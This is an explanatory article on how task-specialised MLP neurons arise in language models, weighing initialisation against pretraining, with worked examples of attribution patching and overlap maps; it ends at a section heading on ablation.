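# How task-specialised neurons form during language-model pretraining, and whether the pattern exists at initialisation

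## What it means for a partition to be present at initialisation

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which software runs the network on large amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to improve the predictions. In trained models, similar tasks, such as two rules of English grammar, rely on many of the same internal units, while grammar and reasoning about physical objects rely on mostly different ones. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports this division in six large models. The standard design of a language model contains no separate compartments for grammar or physics, so the division must come from somewhere else.

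The partition may form during pretraining. However, Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a smaller model from scratch, examined it at every step and concluded that a rough version of the partition exists before any learning. This claim can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to the others.

### Layers, neurons and starting weights

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers with the same design. Each token enters the stack as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention module moves information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each position separately. If *h* is the vector that reaches the MLP, the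 block adds

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

to the residual stream, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is a simple function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

An MLP neuron is one unit of this calculation. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, adds a constant and applies σ. The result is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the neuron's column of W₂ is added to the residual stream. Pythia-410M, the open design that Li and Li used, has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in total.

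Neurons are a sensible unit to count because the activation function σ acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such natural units, because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one could rotate its coordinates without changing the computation. A neuron need not have a single meaning, though, and many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader.

Before training, the software fills the model's weights with random numbers. This stage is called initialisation, or step 0. A random seed determines the numbers, so a different seed gives different weights from the same distribution. A training step is one update of the weights on one batch of text, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step. The Pythia models have checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. *Emergent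 Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses ten such series of checkpoints, each from a different initialisation, for each of five model sizes.

### Tasks, specialisation and modularity

To find the neurons that matter for a task, researchers compare the network's behaviour on minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts with one difference that changes the correct continuation. For example, the verb should be "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". A method called attribution patching estimates how much each neuron contributes to the difference in behaviour, and the neurons with the highest scores form the task's top-neuron set. The overlap of two tasks is defined here as the number of neurons their sets share, divided by the set size.

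Functional specialisation means that a neuron, or a group of neurons, matters for some tasks and not for others. Modularity also requires the specialised neurons to group by domain, which is a set of tasks assumed to need the same kind of processing. If each of twenty tasks had its own neurons, shared with no other task, the network would be highly specialised but not modular, because two grammar tasks would share no more neurons than a grammar task and a physics task. A partition is a division of neurons into sets that serve different tasks or domains.

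Saying that a neuron "serves" a task at step 0 can mislead, because an untrained network cannot choose between "is" and "are" better than chance. Some of its neurons still shift the balance between the two words more than others do, so the neurons can be ranked and the top ones identified. Li and Li write that at step 0 "there are no circuits to describe", only a statistical alignment between the inputs, the random weights and the output.

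### Four claims

A statement that initialisation fixes the partition can contain any of these claims:

- (a) Common pattern: the architecture and the inputs give every random network the same pattern of overlaps.
- (b) Allocation by the draw: the particular random weights decide which neurons end up serving which task.
- (c) Persistence: the pattern at step 0 lasts through training.
- (d) Causation: the initial pattern produces the final one, so that a network with a different initial pattern would finish with a different partition.

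The common pattern can exist without the rest, as in this small invented network. The network has one layer of ten neurons, and we consider three tasks. Grammar task 1 uses pairs such as "this book" and "these books", and grammar task 2 uses irregular nouns, such as "this man" and "these men". In both, the prompt contains only "this" or "these". The physics task is to judge whether an object floats, and its pairs replace "wooden" with "iron". Each task's top-neuron set contains three neurons.

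Replacing "this" with "these" changes the input to the neurons by some vector *d*, so the weighted sum of a neuron with input weights *w* changes by *w·d*. Both grammar tasks make the same replacement, so the same neurons react most strongly in both, whatever the random weights are. The replacement in the physics task changes the input by another vector, *e*. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the correlation between *w·d* and *w·e* equals the cosine of the angle between *d* and *e*. That cosine is 1 for identical replacements and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The word vectors are also random at step 0, but the argument still works because each word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Actual attribution scores also include the neuron's effect on the output, and deeper layers mix the inputs, so real overlaps will follow this pattern less exactly.

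Two random sets of three neurons out of ten share 0.9 neurons on average, so the baseline overlap, expected without any task-specific sharing, is 0.9/3 = 0.3. The table shows one possible history, with the neurons numbered 1 to 10.

| Network and time | Grammar task 1 | Grammar task 2 | Physics task | Overlap of the two grammar tasks | Overlap of each grammar task with physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
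| A, step 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 7, 9 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B (another seed), step 0 | 5, 8, 10 | 5, 6, 8 | 1, 8, 9 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A, halfway | 1, 5, 6 | 2, 8, 10 | 3, 6, 8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A, end | 5, 6, 10 | 5, 8, 10 | 1, 2, 4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A retrained on reordered text, end | 1, 7, 9 | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6, 8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A with edited starting weights, step 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 5, 8 | 3, 7, 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
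| A with edited starting weights, end | 2, 6, 9 | 2, 5, 9 | 1, 4, 10 | 2/3 | 0 |

Networks A and B have the same overlaps at step 0, so the common pattern is real. The starting weights do not determine the final allocation, because a second run from the same weights ends with entirely different neurons for every task. The pattern also does not persist through training. Halfway through, the grammar tasks share no neurons, and neuron 2, which belonged to both grammar sets at step 0, ends up in the physics set. Editing the starting weights to bring the grammar overlap down to about its baseline still leaves the final overlap at 2/3, so the initial pattern was not needed to produce it. Someone who measured network A only at step 0 and at the end would find a grammar overlap of 2/3 both times, and could easily conclude that an initial partition had survived.

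### Structure from inputs, and structure from the draw

There is good evidence that inputs give structure to the activations of untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into simpler components, to trained Pythia models and to versions with random weights. Automatic ratings of how well a short description fits a component were often similar for the two, especially in the larger models. The ratings fell to near chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, which suggests that consistent inputs produce the structure. The components from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

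The trace at initialisation is limited. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for 175 candidate features in untrained versions of three models. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 before training and 0.76 to 0.84 after, where 0.5 is chance. No candidate passed the detection threshold in two of the untrained models, and 11 did in the third. The paper attributes the above-chance signal to similarity between input vectors that survives multiplication by random weights. This explanation fits the common pattern in the ten-neuron example, although neither study measured overlap between tasks.

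The clearest case of allocation by the draw comes from a very small network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. Each neuron comes to specialise in one frequency, a wave with a certain number of cycles around the clock. At initialisation, every frequency has the same strength in every neuron, but each has its own phase difference D, an angle that depends on the random weights. The frequency with the smallest value of min(D, 2π − D), the distance from zero the short way round the circle, ends up strongest. If neurons do not influence one another, as the proof assumes, the random weights fully determine which frequency each neuron specialises in, even though a measurement of strength at step 0 would find no specialisation. Finding no specialisation at initialisation therefore does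 not rule out (b).

"Initialisation" can also mean the recipe for drawing the weights, rather than a particular draw. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a linear network with two hidden neurons. They define a neuron's imbalance λ as its squared output weight minus the sum of its squared input weights, a quantity that stays constant during training. Learning speed depends on √(4s² + λ²), where *s* is the strength of the relation to be learned. If one neuron has a much larger imbalance than the other, it can learn the whole relation before the other has begun. If their imbalances are similar, each neuron learns part of it. The recipe therefore affects whether neurons specialise, and the draw affects which of them does. Every seed uses the same recipe, so the recipe's effects belong with those of the architecture under (a). Both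 results come from networks far simpler than a language model, so they show that such effects are possible but reveal little about their size in Pythia.

### Persistence and cause

Persistence can mean that the overlaps stay the same even if the neurons behind them change, or, more strongly, that the same neurons stay in place. Barez and colleagues note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm continues, so in practice the weaker kind of persistence can hold without the stronger.

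Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found initial structure that did not last. They ranked neurons in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M by how well their activations predicted that a sentence contained a given concept. At initialisation, the 500 best neurons were most concentrated in the first layer, which Riemenschneider and Frank attributed to words the sentences shared. The concentration grew by step 1,000, but by step 100,000 the neurons were distributed very differently across the layers. This result is about which layers the neurons are in rather than which tasks share them, and it does not establish whether other seeds start out the same way.

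Even perfect persistence would not show that the initial pattern caused the final one. In the ten-neuron example, both grammar tasks use the same exchange of words, and this similarity remains after training. The similarity could produce a high overlap at step 0 and again at the end without the first influencing the second. Conversely, an initial pattern could steer the first updates and then disappear.

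### Gradual growth and sudden appearance

Other papers attribute specialisation to training. *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) reports a specialisation score of about 0.1 at initialisation, which rose to between 0.5 and 0.6 by step 5,000 and then levelled off. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) selects a group of Pythia neurons at the final checkpoint and traces them back through training. These neurons specialised early and then stabilised, and the change closely tracked the models' accuracy on grammar tests. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests whether networks represent who did what to whom. Pretrained networks scored 12 to 19 points higher on F1 (an accuracy measure out of 100) than random networks of the same architecture.

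Another view is that specialisation appears abruptly once the network starts to learn a task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes abilities that emerge suddenly when a model learns the relevant attention pattern, at a time that depends partly on chance. Han and colleagues also found that GPT-2, an older model that could not do their reasoning tasks, lacked the finer division between kinds of reasoning, as expected if the division depends on learning. The gradual and abrupt views are closer than they look, because many small, gradual changes in individual components can add up to a sudden change in the whole, as Barez and colleagues point out. Neither view excludes a common pattern at step 0, which training could strengthen or replace. The table therefore gives each view in its pure form.

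| Claim or view | At step 0 | Across random seeds | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Common pattern | Some task pairs overlap clearly more than the baseline | The same pairs overlap by similar amounts | No prediction |
| (b) Allocation by the draw | The overlaps may be flat, but the starting weights predict the final sets | Each seed has its own allocation | Runs from the same weights end with the same neurons, even on reordered text |
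| (c) Persistence | A pattern exists | Each seed keeps its own initial pattern | The same overlaps, or on the stronger reading the same neurons, at every checkpoint |
| (d) Causation | A pattern exists that an experimenter can alter | Seeds with different initial patterns finish differently | Altering the initial pattern alters the final one |
| Gradual growth | Overlaps close to the baseline | Similar slow rises | Related tasks overlap more and more, then level off |
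| Sudden appearance | Overlaps close to the baseline | Jumps, possibly at different steps | High overlap only for tasks the network has learned |

Comparing seeds is a good way to test for the common pattern, but a poor way to test allocation. Neuron 5 in one network has no special relation to neuron 5 in another, because renumbering a layer's neurons, together with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Different seeds will therefore have different neurons in their top sets on every view in the table. To test allocation, an experimenter has to train more than once from the same starting weights and vary something else, such as the order of the text. Li and Li observed that two closely related grammar tasks already share many neurons at step 0, with similar overlaps across seeds. This is evidence for (a), but the other three claims need evidence from later in training.

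## Scoring neurons with attribution patching

All four claims are about which neurons belong in each task's top-neuron set, so testing them depends on how we score neurons. The most direct method is activation patching, in which we run the network on the original prompt, say "the keys", but replace one neuron's activation with its value on the alternative prompt, "the key". If the network's preference for "are" over "is" drops, the neuron was contributing to that preference.

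Activation patching intervenes directly on the network, so it measures each neuron's effect exactly, but it needs a separate run for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two runs and a gradient.

### The formula

The network outputs a number called a logit for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Let M be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". For a single neuron, let zₒ be its activation on the original prompt and zₐ its activation on the alternative prompt. Let F(z) be the value of M when the network runs on the original prompt with this neuron's activation set to z. The exact effect of the patch is F(zₒ) − F(zₐ).

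A Taylor expansion approximates F near zₒ by a straight line:

F(zₐ) ≈ F(zₒ) + (zₐ − zₒ) F′(zₒ)

Rearranging gives the attribution score:

F(zₒ) − F(zₐ) ≈ (zₒ − zₐ) F′(zₒ)

Han and colleagues score a neuron by subtracting its activation on the alternative prompt from its activation on the original prompt, then multiplying the difference by the gradient F′, which is the change in M per unit change in the activation. Li and Li adopted this score from them.

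The expansion omits a term of about ½(zₐ − zₒ)² F″(zₒ), so the estimate gets worse as the activation difference grows and as F curves more. For neurons in the last layer, F is almost linear because their output goes to the logits with only a normalisation step in between. The output of earlier neurons passes through more nonlinear layers, so F can curve more.

The procedure for one task has five steps:

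1. Write minimal pairs in which both prompts have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt corresponds to a position in the other.
2. Run the network on both prompts and record the activation of every MLP neuron.
3. Calculate M on one of the two runs and do a backward pass. This is the calculation that training uses to decide how to adjust the weights, and it gives the gradient for every neuron at once.
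4. Multiply each neuron's activation difference by its gradient.
5. Add up each neuron's scores over all pairs and rank the neurons by the total.

Most tasks in Han and colleagues' study have about 1,000 pairs. The researchers excluded pairs whose two versions differed in length and pairs in which the model got either version wrong. An untrained network gets both versions right only by luck.

### Three invented neurons

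Suppose that, for one pair of prompts, neuron P's activation differs between the prompts but has almost no influence on the verb. Neuron Q influences the verb but is about equally active on both prompts. Neuron R's activation differs between the prompts and also influences the verb.

| Neuron | Activation on "the keys" | Activation on "the key" | Difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
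| P | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Q | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| R | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Only R gets a high score. Ranking by the activation difference alone would put P first, and ranking by the gradient alone would put Q first. In Li and Li's model, the gradient alone was a poor predictor of the score. The rank correlation between the size of a neuron's gradient and the size of its attribution score was at most 0.30.

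To compare R's score with the exact patch, suppose that R affects the verb only through one later neuron, which adds 0.8 × max(0, z − 1) to M, where z is R's activation. On the original prompt z is 2.0, so the later neuron adds 0.8. When the patch changes z to 0.5, the later neuron adds nothing. The exact effect is therefore 0.8, and the estimate of 1.2 is 50% too high. The estimate assumes that M keeps falling at the same rate as z drops from 2.0 to 0.5, but M stops falling once z reaches 1.

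If we instead take the gradient at 0.5, the activation on the alternative prompt, the slope is zero, so the score is too. The same neuron can therefore look very important or irrelevant, depending on which prompt we use to compute the gradient.

### Which prompt supplies the gradient

The derivation above starts from the original prompt and estimates what the network loses when a neuron takes its alternative value. The calculation can also start from the alternative prompt and estimate how much of the original behaviour returns when a neuron takes its original value. The formula has the same form, with the gradient taken on the alternative run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the first as a test of whether an activation is necessary and the second as a test of whether it is sufficient.

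The two tests can disagree even without any approximation error. Suppose M equals the larger of two neurons' activations, and both activations are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative. Removing one neuron's original value leaves M at 1 because the other neuron's activation is still 1, but restoring one neuron's original value in the alternative run raises M from 0 to 1. If M instead equals the smaller of the two activations, removing one original value lowers M to 0, while restoring one leaves M at 0.

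Han and colleagues describe their score in two ways. Their main text refers to replacing activations with those from the alternative version, while their supplement refers to restoring original activations in the alternative run. Their formula fits either description, so anyone who wants to reproduce their neuron sets, or compare sets across checkpoints, has to choose one and use it throughout.

### Position and output

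A neuron has a separate activation at every position in the prompt. Han and colleagues, and later Li and Li, use only the last position, just before the answer. In "The keys on the table", they would count a neuron that is active at "table", after attention has carried the information about "keys" there, but not one that reacts only at "keys" itself. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add up each neuron's scores over all positions. Kramár and colleagues treat each neuron at each position as a separate unit.

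Under the last-position rule, a first-layer neuron can have a nonzero score only if the two prompts end in different tokens. In Pythia, a layer's attention module and MLP work in parallel on the same input, so a first-layer neuron receives only the token at its own position. It can respond to the difference between prompts that end in "this" and "these". If the prompts end in "this bad" and "these bad", the last token is the same, so every first-layer neuron has the same activation on both prompts and scores exactly zero, whatever the weights. The choice of position is enough to produce the exact zero of this kind that Li and Li report for their adjective task.

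The logit difference is a suitable output measure for a linear estimate because it is a linear function of the logits. But Kramár and colleagues point out that it depends on the alternative answer, which may be arbitrary when many continuations are plausible. They instead used the log-probability of the correct token, which involves the logits of the whole vocabulary.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular measure of how far patching moves the network's output probabilities from their normal values, does not work for attribution patching. Without a patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every neuron scores zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this problem by using task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

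### Neurons or edges

Syed and colleagues scored edges rather than neurons. An edge is a connection between two components, such as an attention head and a later MLP, and its score estimates the effect of changing only what passes along it. Edge scores show the route that information takes, which neuron scores do not, but there are many more edges than neurons to score. Pythia-410M has about 4.6 billion pairs of neurons in different layers.

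Neuron scores are enough to study which neurons two tasks share. According to Kramár and colleagues, a linear estimate is also likely to be more accurate for a small unit such as a neuron, because replacing it disturbs the network less than replacing a whole layer.

### Signed and absolute scores

A positive score means the neuron's response to the contrast favours the correct answer, and a negative score means it favours the wrong one. The sign doesn't depend on which prompt we call the original, because swapping the labels reverses both the activation difference and M, and the two reversals cancel. However, swapping may change which prompt the gradient comes from.

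Han and colleagues keep only neurons with positive totals. This fits their aim of finding neurons that support the task, but it excludes any that strongly oppose the correct answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) rank by absolute value for this reason in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, though they acknowledge that selecting the highest signed scores would pick out a part of the network that performs the task better.

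The scores also depend on whether one takes absolute values before or after combining pairs. A neuron that scores +1 on one pair and −1 on another has a total of 0, but its absolute scores add up to 2. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over pairs, so that opposite effects don't cancel. The disadvantage is that a neuron with large but inconsistent effects can then rank as high as one that helps on every pair.

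Li and Li ranked neurons by signed score and by absolute score, then compared the top 983 (1% of the total) from each ranking. The Jaccard index of the two sets, which is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one, was at most about 0.28. This means that at most about 44% of the neurons in one set were also in the other.

Simple arithmetic can account for most of this apparent disagreement between the methods. Suppose positive and negative totals are equally common and equally large. About half of the top 983 neurons by absolute total will then have positive totals. These neurons will also be in the top 983 by signed total, because fewer than 983 neurons have larger totals. The two sets therefore share about 491 neurons, which gives a Jaccard index of about one third.

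Li and Li's appendix also lists intersections of 483, 501 and 492 neurons at step 0, and of 572, 596 and 484 at step 85. If these compare the same two rankings, the step 0 counts are almost exactly half of 983, as expected. However, the six counts would give Jaccard indices between 0.33 and 0.44 rather than at most 0.28, and the paper does not explain the difference. Either way, switching rankings replaces around half of the top neurons, so overlaps from signed and absolute rankings are not comparable. Li and Li use the signed ranking for all their main results.

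### Saturation

Attribution patching can miss an important neuron when the gradient comes from a flat part of a curve. This is called saturation, as happened with neuron R when the gradient came from the alternative prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that saturation often affects attention. The attention module divides a fixed total weight among the positions in the text. When one position has nearly all of it, a small change in the inputs makes almost no difference, even if a large change would move the weight elsewhere. They therefore recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the inputs to attention takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the network on a prompt).

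A simpler precaution for MLP neurons is to measure the activation after the function σ rather than before it. Suppose that σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and that a neuron's weighted sum is −1 on the prompt that supplies the gradient and 3 on the other. If we measure before σ, the gradient is zero because σ is flat at −1, so the score is also zero. If we measure after σ, the activation difference is 3, and the gradient depends only on later computation. Kramár and colleagues measure after σ, as do Han and colleagues. This avoids the error from the neuron's own nonlinearity, but not the errors from nonlinearities in later layers.

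Hanna and colleagues deal with flat regions more generally by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. For neuron R, we could move the activation from 0.5 to 2.0 in five equal steps and take the slope after each step. The slopes at 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0 are 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.64. The score is therefore 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96. The exact effect is 0.8, and more steps would bring the score closer to it.

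Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the vectors that represent the words of the two prompts, runs the network on each blend, and collects the gradients. It does this instead of moving each neuron separately. They recommend five blends, which requires about five times as much computation for the gradients.

EAP-IG was tested for faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The selected part of the network is faithful if the behaviour stays the same when everything outside that part is replaced with its values on the alternative prompt. EAP-IG did as well as the single-gradient method or better on every task, although exact activation patching sometimes beat both. This is good evidence that averaging gradients helps in a trained model.

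### Cancellation

A neuron can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. If the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in one can make the estimated total far too small. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the true total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

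Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. A cancellation that depends on one layer disappears when the method blocks that layer. In Pythia-410M, this would take 24 extra backward passes per pair, or about half as much work if the software reuses intermediate results.

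The remedy is less useful when there are many pairs. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular wording, so if the method misses a neuron on one pair, it usually finds it on others. For MLP neurons and a large set of pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching without either correction. Studies that map neurons across tasks meet both conditions.

### How far to trust the ranking

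Results from Syed and colleagues suggest that attribution patching can rank connections usefully even when its individual scores are inaccurate. They compared estimated and exact scores for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the exact effects. Yet in two of three tasks, their method was better than a slower one based on exact patching at recovering the connections that human researchers had previously identified.

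Kramár and colleagues ran the most relevant test, because they scored individual neurons in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much computation each method needed to find the units with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including on a set of prompts that call for "a" or "an".

However, they assumed that researchers would check the top-ranked neurons with exact patching, so they did not measure how many unimportant neurons rank highly or how accurate the sizes of the scores are. A study that uses the top 1% without this check keeps all the false positives in it. To look for important neurons that the ranking missed, they suggest exactly patching random groups of low-ranked neurons, which puts a statistical upper limit on the effect of any neuron left out.

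Han and colleagues cite attribution patching's near state-of-the-art results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests for such methods. The benchmark's tasks include multiple-choice science questions, which require a network that can already answer them. These results support using the method on finished models, but they provide little evidence about its accuracy in the first steps of training.

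Different gradient methods can also select very different neurons. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which multiplies the same activation difference by a modified gradient. This gradient treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants and replaces the local slope of σ with the ratio of its output to its input. In five models of up to 4 billion parameters, the two methods' neuron sets for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.16.

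The low figure is partly due to how they built the sets. They took the top 10% of neurons for each example and kept those that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 examples. With EAP-IG, these recurring neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's set. The methods also used different prompts for the gradient, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of modifying the gradient. Still, the result is a reason not to read a top-neuron set as a list of the parts that carry out a task every time. A neuron's total score over many pairs can be high because it helps a little on most of them or a lot on a few.

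A constant bias in attribution patching distorts comparisons between tasks or checkpoints less than a changing one. If the method misses the same kind of neuron in two grammar tasks, the overlap between them may still be informative. But the shape of F changes as the weights change, so the accuracy of the estimate may also change during training. A measured rise in overlap could then partly reflect this change in accuracy. Comparing the estimates with exact patching on a sample of neurons at several checkpoints would show how large this effect is.

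### Cost

Attribution patching is useful for studying training mainly because it needs much less compute than exact patching. Exactly patching every neuron of Pythia-410M at one position takes 98,304 forward passes per pair. With 14 tasks, the number in Li and Li's study, and 1,000 pairs per task, a single checkpoint would require about 1.4 billion forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 28,000 forward and 14,000 backward passes for the same checkpoint.

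Scoring all 14 tasks takes less than a fifth of the computation of one of Li and Li's training steps, which processes about 2.1 million tokens forwards and backwards. This estimate assumes that the prompts average 20 tokens and that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Li and Li could therefore score every neuron at every step, whereas exact patching would have limited them to a few checkpoints or a small sample of neurons.

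The advantage shrinks for larger models. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) say that attribution methods often need too much computation and memory for large models or many checkpoints. They used information flow routes to study 40 checkpoints and the final version of a 7-billion-parameter model. This method traces the output back through the network and keeps only the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold. It scales better and requires less careful prompt design, but they applied it to whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so their results can't show whether two tasks use the same neurons within a block.

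## Turning neuron scores into a map of shared neurons

Attribution patching gives every neuron one score per task. To see which tasks use the same neurons, we can reduce these scores to one number for each pair of tasks, the overlap of their top-neuron sets. The steps are:

1. Choose a cutoff, such as 0.1% of the network's neurons.
2. For each task, put that many of the highest-scoring neurons into its top-neuron set.
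3. Compute the overlap of every pair of sets and arrange the results in a square table, with one row and one column per task.
4. Average the overlaps of task pairs from the same domain, then those of pairs from different domains.
5. Shuffle the domain labels among the tasks many times, and count how often the shuffled labels give a difference as large as the real one.

The table from step 3 is the map. Its numbers depend so much on the choices in steps 1 and 3 that readers can't compare two studies without knowing those choices.

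### Two measures of overlap

Suppose two sets contain *k* neurons each and have *m* in common. The measure in the ten-neuron example was the fraction of set size, *s* = *m*/*k*. Many papers use the Jaccard index instead. Since 2*k* − *m* neurons are in at least one of the sets, the index is

J = m/(2k − m) = s/(2 − s)

and, in the other direction, s = 2J/(1 + J). Both measures are 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. In between, the Jaccard index is always lower. Two sets that share half their neurons have *s* = 0.5 but J = 1/3.

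Mistral-Small-24B, the smallest of the six large models that Han and colleagues mapped, has 1,310,720 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% set contains 1,311. Across the six models, the average Jaccard index was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 1,311 neurons, a Jaccard index of 12.9% means *s* = 0.258/1.129 = 0.229, or about 300 shared neurons. An index of 3.0% means *s* = 0.058, or about 76 shared neurons. Same-domain overlap is therefore 4.3 times different-domain overlap when measured by the Jaccard index, and 3.9 times when measured by *s*.

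The conversion is exact for a single pair of tasks, but applying it to an average over many pairs slightly overestimates the average *s*. It also requires the two sets to be the same size. If one set is four times as large as the other, the Jaccard index cannot exceed 0.25, even when the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

Two random sets of 1,311 neurons from this model would share only one or two, so tasks from different domains have far more neurons in common than expected by chance. Most of the neurons do differ between domains, which supports Han and colleagues' description of the sets as largely distinct, but the domains are not independent.

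### Testing the domain labels

Standard significance tests assume independent observations, but overlaps are not independent. Each of the 46 tasks belongs to 45 pairs, so one unusual task can raise or lower all 45 overlaps. A permutation test avoids this problem by keeping the overlaps fixed and shuffling only the labels.

In a small invented example, two grammar tasks have an overlap of 0.20 and two physics tasks have an overlap of 0.12. The four mixed pairs have overlaps of 0.03, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02. The average is 0.16 within domains and 0.03 across them, a difference of 0.13. The only two other ways to divide the four tasks into pairs both give a negative difference. The real labels therefore give the largest of the three possible differences, so the p-value is 1/3. Four tasks are too few for a significant result, however clear the grouping. With 46 tasks there are too many possible labellings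 to check, so Han and colleagues drew 10,000 at random.

A low p-value shows that the overlaps follow the domain labels, but not why. Tasks in one domain may need the same computation, or they may just have similar words, prompt formats or answers.

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks without using the labels. They linked each task to the five tasks it overlapped with most, then repeatedly merged the closest groups until four remained. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Because they fixed the number of groups at four, they could find that a task belonged in a different domain, but not that there were three or six domains instead of four.

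### The map of six large models

The six models had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters and came from four families (Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama). All were instruction-tuned, which means that their developers had trained them further to follow instructions. Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a network of areas in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as agreement between subject and verb, or the plural of an invented word.
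- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and short computer programs.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether an object floats or whether a stack is stable.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as what a person feels after losing a competition.

The researchers acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in brain experiments, so their assignment to domains is partly a hypothesis. They used a task for a model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Between 35 and 46 tasks per model met this condition.

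The difference between 12.9% and 3.0% was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). In every model, overlap was higher within domains (11.1% to 14.2%) than across them (2.3% to 3.5%). The models also largely agreed on which pairs of tasks overlapped most. The average rank correlation between two models' maps (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings) was 0.70. The grouping without labels closely but not exactly matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

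The four domains differed mainly in which neurons they used within the same layers, so a map of whole layers would not have shown most of the separation. The neurons for all four domains were mostly in the middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in early ones.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy drop on other domains' tasks |
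|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The overlaps are Jaccard indices, and the last two columns come from the ablation experiments below. Formal reasoning strongly influences the overall averages because its 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 pairs within domains. If each domain counted equally, the average overlap within domains would be about 11% rather than 12.9%, still far above 3.0%.

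Some of the tasks are also close variants of each other. Eight of the formal tasks are arithmetic problems that differ only in the operation, the number of terms, and whether the problem is in symbols or words. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner ("this" or "these") and a noun. High overlap between such variants is weak evidence for a domain as broad as language or formal reasoning. Better evidence comes from dissimilar tasks that the human brain handles with the same network, such as mathematics and computer code. Han and colleagues report that these tasks also share substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains.

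### Checking the map by ablation

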